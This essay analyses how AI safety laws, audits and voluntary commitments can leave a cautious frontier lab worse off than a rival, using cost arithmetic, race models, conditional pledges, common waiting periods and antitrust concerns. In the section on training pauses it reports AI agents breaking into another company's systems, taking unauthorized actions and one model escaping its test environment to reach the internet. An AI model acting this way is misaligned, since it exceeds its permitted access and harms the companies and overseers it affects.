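# Designing AI oversight so that voluntary caution is not penalized

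## How a cautious company can end up worse off

Voluntary restraint is a limit that a company puts on its own training, release or use of a model when no law requires it. A company might hold back a finished model for more testing, publish a strict policy about what it will release, or tell a government about a danger it has found in its own system. Any of these can leave it worse off than a rival that does none of them. Much of the loss comes from competition, but some comes from oversight itself, because the laws, audits and agreements that governments use to supervise AI companies can disadvantage those that make promises and disclosures.

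Suppose two frontier developers ("labs"), companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, finish new models in the same month. Both run the same internal test and find that their model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Lab A holds its model for six weeks, builds safeguards and sends a state agency a written account of the test. Lab B judges the risk tolerable and ships on schedule. For six weeks, Lab B signs up customers who would otherwise have compared the two models. Lab A has also stated in writing that its model was dangerous, and if anyone later uses that model in a break-in, the victim's lawyers will want to use the statement against the lab.

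The two labs are invented, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a similar delay on November 30, 2026. It said it would delay its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei had said in October that the company held back an earlier model, Mythos, for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe this fear among staff at the two companies, which compete directly.

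### The oversight now in force

California regulated frontier developers first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a company's policy saying which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. They have fifteen days to report a critical safety incident and face fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*

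New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law on December 19, 2025. The governor signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and regularly send a state office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer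 must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the act gives private parties no right to sue under it.

Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which passed the state's House of Representatives 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The reporting deadline and the fines match New York's. The audit requirement is new. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other,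 and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and describes every material deviation from the act's requirements. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within thirty days.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, covers much more than California's law, including a broad range of high-risk uses of AI. Brookings notes that California asks for more in one respect, since it has companies publish their safety frameworks, while the EU has them submit the material privately to regulators. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one recognized way for developers to show that they comply with the EU rules.

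The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, a pledge that remains voluntary according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A separate voluntary framework, under an executive order of June 2, provides for government review of frontier systems. The administration had still not released it in September, when a group of advocates asked for its publication in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026).

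The New York and Illinois laws would treat Lab A and Lab B less differently than one might expect. Under both, a "critical safety incident" requires actual harm, or a model that deceives its own developer outside a test designed to provoke the deception. A dangerous ability that appears in a deliberate test and hurts nobody does not qualify, so Lab A's prompt report is voluntary. Lab B must summarize its risk assessment when it releases its model, but neither act sets a level of risk above which a model must stay off the market. Each act requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so if Lab B's framework leaves the release decision to its managers' judgment, releasing the model does not violate that framework.

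*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) defends these laws, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) makes a similar case for SB 53: companies design their own safety practices, public bodies check the claims, and the evidence informs later policy. That is a reasonable way to learn about a new industry. But it depends on companies being willing to make commitments and write down what they find, and doing so can leave a cautious company worse off.

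### What caution costs

Six quantities decide whether caution pays. Each measures the difference between doing what Lab A did and doing what Lab B did. Caution pays when

V + C ≥ M + P + D + T

The amounts below are invented, in millions of dollars, and serve only to show how the terms combine.

| Term | What it measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| V | Harm to itself that the lab avoids | 20 |
| C | Any credit or protection the law gives for restraint | 0 |
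| M | Lost market position | 60 |
| P | Expected penalties for breaking its own promises | 5 |
| D | Cost of what it discovers and discloses | 15 |
| T | Cost of the stricter rules its caution invites | 10 |

The left side comes to $20 million and the right side to $90 million, so Lab A loses $70 million by being careful. Oversight causes $30 million of that loss (P + D + T). The market causes the other $40 million, which is the $60 million lost position minus the $20 million of harm that the lab avoided.

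V looks small because it counts only harm to the lab, such as lawsuits, repairs and customers who leave after an accident. Suppose the six-week delay also spares other people $500 million in losses. V includes none of that money unless those people could have recovered it from Lab A. A delay can therefore be worthwhile for the public but a bad decision for the company.

The standard description of M is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting although all would do better by cooperating. Wildeford applies this to the labs in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris AI summit of early 2025. All labs benefit from lower risk and steadier public trust if they all keep strong safety practices, but if only some do, the others move faster, spend less on safety and may take the market. M therefore depends largely on what rivals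 do, and it would shrink if Lab B also had to wait.

P arises because a specific promise is easier to break than a vague one. Suppose Lab A's framework commits it to outside testing of every safeguard before release. If it skips one test, the attorney general can compare its conduct with the text. Lab B promised only to "consider" outside testing, so she has nothing to compare. The fines are now modest. New York's amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation carries up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. A 50% chance of the maximum fine for a first violation would have cost a lab $5 million in expectation under the original text, and now costs $0.5 million. A P of 5 now requires repeated violations or losses beyond the fine, such as a canceled contract.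 The cut doesn't only benefit cautious labs, because it also lowers the expected penalty for a lab that ignores its framework altogether.

New York and Illinois have partly addressed D by exempting reports of critical safety incidents, and assessments of the risk from internal use, from public-records requests. California does the same, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). But Lab A's account of its test was not an incident report, and unless it was an internal-use assessment, neither the New York nor the Illinois act expressly exempts it. New York's office may also pass exempt incident reports to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The New York and Illinois acts both say that their duties add to those under other law, so a developer that has complied in full can still be sued for ordinary negligence. Wildeford points out that industry practice,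 which often grows out of voluntary commitments, can help a court decide what reasonable care required.

T is the most speculative of the six, and it can help a company as well as hurt it. The New York legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as best practice, that not all developers were giving the public enough information, and that disclosure should therefore be mandatory. What some companies had done voluntarily became a duty for all of them. This may help a lab that already meets the new standard, because the rule now binds its rivals too. Brookings reports that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said the requirements largely matched what it was already doing. T hurts a company when lawmakers take its best performance as proof that it can manage still more, or when the new rule applies to it but not to its competitors.

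### Removing a penalty and paying for restraint

Proposals to "reward" cautious labs often conflate two goals that require very different amounts of C. The first is oversight that adds no penalty, which requires C to cover P + D + T, or 30 in the example. Lab A would then still lose 40, but only because of the market. The second is oversight that fully compensates restraint, which requires C to reach 70, so that Lab A breaks even. (A government can also lower P, D or T directly instead of granting C. The arithmetic is the same as long as no protection is counted twice.) Economists would call only the second incentive compatible in this example, meaning that the conduct the rule is supposed to produce is also the conduct that serves the regulated party best.

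With these numbers, the first goal does not change what a purely profit-seeking lab does, because the lab will ship whether it loses 40 or 70 by waiting. The goal matters for labs closer to breaking even. If only V changes, a lab with V below 60 loses by waiting because of the market alone, and a lab with V of 90 or more does better to wait even with the burden that oversight adds. Between 60 and 90, the lab would wait if left alone and ships only because oversight has made waiting a loss. No one knows how many real decisions fall in that band, though it seems likely to widen as models grow more dangerous to their own makers and as new laws increase P, D and T.

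A government could reasonably want the first goal without the second. It wrote the rules behind P, D and T and can rewrite them, often at little public expense. But it did not create M and can hardly measure it. Only Lab A knows which customers it lost during those six weeks, and if the payment rises with the reported loss, Lab A has an incentive to exaggerate it. The government would also have trouble telling restraint from an ordinary delay, since a lab whose model was not ready in October could call the delay caution and claim the payment. And some delays are mistakes that withhold a useful and reasonably safe model from the public, which a government would not want to finance.

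If a delay spares other people $500 million of harm, it is worth $70 million of public money, and a government that pays only $30 million loses that benefit to save $40 million. The government could also close the gap without paying Lab A. A rule that makes Lab B wait too reduces M. Stronger liability for the harm that a hasty release causes raises V, because Lab A then avoids a larger loss by waiting. But both options impose a judgment about acceptable risk on companies that disagree.

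Even the first goal takes some care, because the public learns very little from a promise that carries no penalty if broken, and a report has limited value to investigators if they are never allowed to use it. The aim is to remove the extra burden Lab A bears because it promised and disclosed more than Lab B. A lab that lies about its tests should still be penalized.

### Three forms of legal protection

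Lawmakers who supply C mostly use one of three devices. A safe harbor protects a party from a stated legal consequence if it meets stated conditions. An affirmative defense defeats or reduces a claim if the defendant proves it. A rebuttable presumption settles a point in a party's favor unless the other side proves otherwise. The terms overlap in practice because "safe harbor" refers to a result, which a statute can deliver through a defense or a presumption.

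The form of legal protection determines who has to prove what. Suppose a company whose network was breached sues Lab A for negligence and cites the lab's own report. Lab A had followed a recognized testing standard. Under a safe harbor for companies that follow the standard, the claim fails once the court finds that Lab A met the conditions. With an affirmative defense, Lab A must prove that it met the standard, and it loses the protection if its evidence is weak. With a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the court presumes Lab A was careful unless the plaintiff shows otherwise, perhaps with an email revealing that engineers tested an older version of the model.

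A lab would value these differently. Suppose D is 15 and, for simplicity, consists entirely of expected damages from such suits. A safe harbor whose conditions the lab is certain to meet is worth the full 15. A presumption that plaintiffs overcome one time in five is worth 12. An affirmative defense that the lab proves two times in three, after spending $2 million on experts, is worth 8. The order could change with the drafting, since a safe harbor with vague conditions may be worth less than a strong presumption.

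The state acts already contain limited safe harbors. In New York, a developer that includes the required information about a model in a larger document, such as the technical description it publishes at release, is "deemed in compliance" with the duty to publish a transparency report. It can also satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard, if the state office has designated one as equivalent or stricter. Illinois lets developers satisfy its whole act this way, provided that the federal regime includes comparable audits. In both states, a developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and then fails to meet it also violates the state act. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would deem a developer compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements or entered into a qualifying agreement with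 a federal agency.

Both acts also excuse a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists the same exemption. This helps a lab whose honest published risk estimate turns out to be wrong, so it reduces D somewhat, but it does not apply to the negligence suit. The Illinois General Assembly said only that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to disclose more than the minimum. None of these provisions depends on whether the developer held a model back, so C is still zero for Lab A's six weeks of waiting.

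## Losing ground to rivals: conditional promises and common rules

Lab A's caution hurt it mostly through lost market position (M), which depends on what Lab B does. Economists and philosophers have studied this dependence with models of races, which help explain why competitors in a crowded field can all be less careful than they would like to be.

### Why rivals cut safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known of these models, "Racing to the Precipice", in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, which represents its speed without precautions. It chooses a level of safety s, between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow the work, so a team's score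 is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.

The original model also includes a degree of hostility between teams, e. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Suppose that n teams choose their safety levels before anyone knows who is most capable, and that every capability from 0 to μ is equally likely. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d while the rest stay at s, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Each win that it takes from a rival is worth e × s to it. In return it accepts an extra risk d of causing a disaster, but it runs that risk only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

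(d/μ) × e × s = d/n, so s = μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1

Adding rivals doesn't change how much a small cut in safety improves a team's odds of winning, but it makes the team less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster 50% of the time. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. Less hostility makes teams much more careful. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and five each choose 0.4.

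In this model, knowing more about rivals makes disaster more likely. When teams can see one another's capabilities and e is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead. If it takes more precautions than that, the runner-up can overtake it by dropping its own. With two teams and μ at 1, the average lead is a third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. This is a problem for anyone who wants labs to publish what their systems can do, although the model leaves out the purposes of publication, such as letting regulators and outside researchers respond.

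The 2016 model also assumes that the race has a single round, that safety does nothing except slow a team down, and that no customer prefers the safer product. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds, in which safe developers bear a cost and move more slowly, and the risk falls only on the unsafe developer. That risk is closer to an ordinary product accident, while the shared disaster in the 2016 model is closer to what worries people about the most capable systems.

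*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the risk of a very large disaster may not persuade rivals to wait. In standard investment theory, waiting becomes more valuable as the harm from a mistake grows. But waiting loses much of its value when coming second means a heavy loss, and in the paper's model players can race regardless of the size of the catastrophe. A lab that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway will suffer the disaster whether or not it holds back, so the size of the disaster does not affect its decision.

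Voluntary commitments can still hold among competitors under some conditions. Han and colleagues, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), modeled a population of developers in which more successful strategies spread over time. Punishing all risk-taking sometimes led to outcomes that were bad for society. Results were better when developers could choose whether to join a binding agreement to act safely, with sanctions for members that broke it. This arrangement led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario they considered. Either other developers or an institution could impose the sanctions, but the agreement needed sanctions to work. The expected penalty for breaking a promise (P in the earlier sum) burdens a cautious lab, but it may also give rivals a reason to believe the lab's promise.

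### What restraint has cost so far

There is little hard data on how much a company loses by showing restraint, but one example comes from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model still gained 48 of a possible 57.5 points. It is not known how many customers Moonshot lost as a result. Security firms that use AI to test defenses may care about the difference, but most other buyers probably won't notice it. The small drop also limits the safety benefit, because a model that scores 81% can still help an attacker.

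The training pauses of August and September 2026 were more expensive, but they followed accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet Yicai, reported that some of that work had restarted by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a new model would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect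 later ones. The company also estimated that its new monitoring, which continues after a pause ends, uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and had since restarted most of it, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features for a time, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. OpenAI then halted all training and evaluation of its top models from September 20 after one of them escaped its test environment and reached the internet, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written summary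 of a report in The Verge.

These pauses are weaker evidence about voluntary restraint than they seem. A lab whose agents have just broken into another company has strong reasons of its own to stop, including lawsuits and lost trust, so V was unusually high. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described two companies competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow so much that they lost customers to a more capable rival. Some online commenters quoted by Liu suspected marketing, or a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI was also under pressure from investors, who were disappointed that its revenue had grown by only 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion. That result predates the pause, so it is not evidence of what the pause cost.

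Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced on November 30, had no such trigger. Amodei said that no security incident prompted it and that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and to improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart." Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that the delay moves the start of pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

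Holding back a finished model, as Lab A did, loses sales immediately. Starting pretraining late may set a company back much less, because its researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic lost little ground to its rivals, and most of the safety benefit must come from the security work, not the extra time.

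### Reading the share price

Anthropic's shares had begun trading only on November 19. On the day of the announcement, they rose roughly 7% at the open (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026) and closed up 15.86% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). This rise alone does not show that investors reward caution.

To test such a claim, economists usually subtract the change they would have expected without the news. The Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45% that day, so the wider market explains little of the jump. But Anthropic's shares had also risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports, when there was no such announcement. They were recovering from a low of $73.85 the week before, below the $83 at which the company first sold them,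 according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The stock had traded for only six earlier sessions, too few to establish how much it normally moved in a day.

The rise also had rival explanations. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) linked it to rumors that November revenue had beaten expectations. Investors also already knew something about a delay. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic had disclosed that it put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth.

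Swings of this size could easily have hidden a real cost. 金融界 reported that the company was worth $1.32 trillion when its share price was about $100, and that analysts expected fourth-quarter revenue of $21.8 billion. If the delay had wiped out all revenue for six weeks, which nobody expected, the loss would have been about $10 billion, or less than 1% of the company's value. The price is therefore some evidence that investors did not see the delay as a threat to the company, but it cannot show that the delay cost nothing, let alone that it was profitable. A share price also does not separate M from V, since shareholders care only about the total, and it does not measure harm that the delay spares other people.

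### Promises that depend on rivals

A lab that worries about M can promise to be careful on the condition that its competitors are too. OpenAI added such a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

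Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed from its policy a promise not to release models unless it could guarantee proper safeguards in advance. The site Attack of the Fanboy reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to a passage of the policy quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others kept training and deploying systems without strong protections. The new version commits Anthropic to publish more about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic will delay development if it believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

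A table of payoffs shows why such conditions are appealing. It uses V = 20 and M = 60 from the earlier example, leaves out the costs that oversight adds, and assumes that one lab gains whatever market position the other loses. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | A: 20, B: 20 | A: −40, B: 60 |
| **Lab A ships** | A: 60, B: −40 | A: 0, B: 0 |

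This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both labs ship and get 0, although each would get 20 if both waited. Now suppose Lab A announces that it will wait as long as Lab B waits and ship as soon as Lab B does. If Lab B believes this, it no longer expects to get 60 by shipping alone. It can ship and get 0, or wait and get 20, so it waits. The condition protects Lab A from the loss of 40 and gives Lab B a reason to be careful.

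This works only if Lab A reacts quickly. If Lab B's advantage builds up evenly over the six weeks, Lab B gains $10 million for each week it has the market to itself. If Lab A takes more than two weeks to notice and respond, Lab B does better by shipping. Restraint inside a company is much harder to observe than a product launch. A rival could skip a safety test or start a training run early without outsiders knowing, which is one reason Amodei wants outside assessors to have continuing access to AI companies.

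The same conditions can lead every lab to abandon caution. Suppose five labs would each delay releasing a model if all the others did. Lab 1 will wait only if all four others do, Lab 2 only if at least three do, Lab 3 if two do, and Lab 4 if one does. If Lab 5 releases its model, only three other labs are still waiting, so Lab 1 releases too. That leaves Lab 2 with only two others waiting, so it also releases, and Labs 3 and 4 follow. Four labs that wanted to be careful have released their models because Lab 5 did, and none of the four broke its promise.

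The wording can speed up the collapse. A clause triggered by a rival's release "without comparable safeguards" requires a lab to judge the rival's safeguards, and the lab gains from finding them inadequate. OpenAI's clause requires the lab to announce an adjustment, which at least lets others dispute the finding. Under Anthropic's condition about leading the race, two labs that are nearly level can each sincerely believe that the other is ahead, and then the condition applies to neither. Labs that promise to match their competitors can all keep that promise at any shared standard, even a low one.

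Anthropic's stated reason for the change has some merit. A careful lab that stops alone may leave frontier development to less careful ones, and it loses influence over what the industry treats as normal. But even the least careful lab can give this reason, and a lab that thinks well of its own safety work will find it especially persuasive. The physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark blamed the companies for the race, saying it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*.

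In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Quartz (2026) reported that its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Anthropic said it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* criticized this condition and noted that the argument appeared three days after Anthropic filed to go public. Yet in November Anthropic delayed pretraining without waiting for anyone else. A company can do more or less than it promises, and a lab may keep its promises conditional so that it can exceed them without being held to the same standard next time.

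Amodei thinks competition can also push standards up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Almost without fail, he says, those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that a leading company also speeds up the field. The evidence is his own account, and in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that the strategy draws other companies into the race toward superintelligence. Even if Amodei is right, the mechanism seems better suited to practices that attract recruits than to a long delay, which rivals can exploit.

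### A waiting period for every lab

A rule that binds every competitor deals with M more directly. After the incidents of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed, as Nolan reports. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

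Amodei set out his own version in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that the Hugging Face break-in suggested to him that a more capable group of agents, equally badly aligned, could cause catastrophic damage. By "pacing" he means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders to confirm it, rather than halting training. He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek cooperation with authoritarian states. He noted that antitrust law would make some agreements between companies difficult without government help.

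His second essay outlines federal legislation based on this idea. The part most relevant to the race is a waiting period, which Lifland quotes in full. After a company trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it could not use that model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the period substantially. As described, the restriction covers research use and would not by itself stop the company from selling the model. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version on its own, as an experiment.

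The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is roughly what one would expect if M were a serious constraint. A lab that waits alone for 14 days gives its rivals two weeks of faster research, and waiting 60 days would give them more than four times as much. The gap indicates how much longer a lab may be willing to wait when its competitors must wait too, but it doesn't measure M, since a company might also start with a short trial to learn how the procedure works.

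Neither waiting period would slow AI by as much as it appears to. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also ran the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The two sets of estimates are not independent, since they share a forecasting model, and Lifland attaches wide uncertainty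 to all of these numbers. Still, the estimated delays are all well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in his September essay.

In the earlier example, removing M cuts Lab A's loss from $70 million to $10 million. The remaining loss comes from the penalties, disclosures and stricter rules that oversight attaches to caution, which a common wait does not remove. A common wait also shifts some of the burden to other people. When one lab delays a product alone, its customers can buy from a rival, so the loss falls mainly on the lab's owners, but when all labs slow down together, they roughly keep their places and the public waits longer for whatever the next models would have made possible. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His view implies that a delay of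 even a few months would seriously harm some people, but he judges the reduction in risk to be worth it.

The rule would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so the burden on the labs would also depend on what the drafters choose to compare it with. If they choose the best model in the industry, only the leader waits, and a follower that reaches the same level a month later can use its model at once. That closes the gap between them and gives the leader a reason to hide how good its model is. If they choose each company's own previous model, every company waits equally long and their order stays the same, but companies well behind the frontier also wait, with less benefit to safety. A company that has already waited voluntarily, as Anthropic did for 14 days, would want that time to count toward the legal wait rather than add to it.

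### Foreign labs and open weights

A US law would not apply to Moonshot or other Chinese developers. Amodei gives this as one reason for opposing a full stop, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He argues that the United States can hold China back in other ways, mainly through controls on advanced chips, and has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, and notes that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose in his essay. Lifland doubts that a domestic slowdown can go far enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

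These positions are closer than they look. In the race model with visible capabilities, the leader can slow down for safety by up to the length of its lead without falling behind, and the same reasoning applies to countries. A wait that sets the US labs back two to five months could leave them level or ahead if their lead is at least that long, but a slowdown of several years would put them behind unless China slowed down too. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long it takes to make advanced AI safe, which neither export controls nor domestic law can settle.

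Open weights raise a separate problem. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, anyone can download the model, run it, and train it further on the material the developer left out. No agency can impose a waiting period on all of those users. A company under a legal wait could also use an open model in the meantime. This would matter little while open models are weaker than the company's own older ones, but once an open model passes them, the wait would restrain only the most advanced private models, and research everywhere could continue at the level of the best open one. Moonshot's decision to leave material out of training also shows that foreign and open-weight developers sometimes restrain themselves. A conditional agreement with them may be possible, though checking their compliance would be harder than checking a domestic company's.

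### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics have long accused large AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" that some executives who call for regulation stand to profit from barriers that would protect a government-approved cartel from start-ups and open-source competitors. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this accusation.

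Critics can argue that the waiting period serves Anthropic's own interests. Anthropic proposed it less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when it was one of the leading companies. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." A leading company would naturally like a law that kept rivals from overtaking it while it was being careful. Outside evaluators, audits and risk assessments also have fixed costs, which weigh more on a small company than on one worth more than a trillion dollars.

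But any common rule that removes M has to preserve the labs' relative positions to some extent, despite critics' objections, because the fear of losing position discourages labs from waiting. A better test is whether the rule protects its sponsors from companies that pose no comparable risk. A threshold like New York's revenue test can prevent much of that protection, and a start-up below the frontier would have no model subject to the wait.

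Other parts of Amodei's proposal would be odd choices for a company that wanted only protection. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei says that federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not shield companies from liability. Anthropic has also begun to take on some of the burdens before any law requires it to. None of this proves good motives, and a company could sincerely fear catastrophe and still prefer the version of a rule that suits it.

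The agency's discretion is more likely to lead to regulatory capture than the wait itself. An agency that could add months to one company's wait, or block its release, would influence who leads the industry, so every lab would have reason to lobby it. Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects its judgments to be contested under any process, because the science of risk assessment is immature. Congress could instead set the length of the wait by statute. Labs would then have less to lobby for, but the agency could not extend the wait for a model that needed more time.

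## Antitrust protection for companies that slow down together

Labs that don't want to wait for Congress to impose a common delay could agree on one themselves. Suppose Lab A and Lab B sign a contract to hold back their new models for six weeks while both build safeguards. Neither loses customers to the other, and each can go to court if the other ships early. But the contract may be illegal, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade."

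To a customer, this contract looks much like any other agreement between competitors to sell less. Companies can keep prices high without discussing them by jointly limiting supply, which lawyers call an output restriction. If both labs hold back better models, customers keep paying full price for the old ones and can't switch to a rival that has moved ahead. The labs' motive differs from a cartel's, but the effect on customers could be the same for those six weeks.

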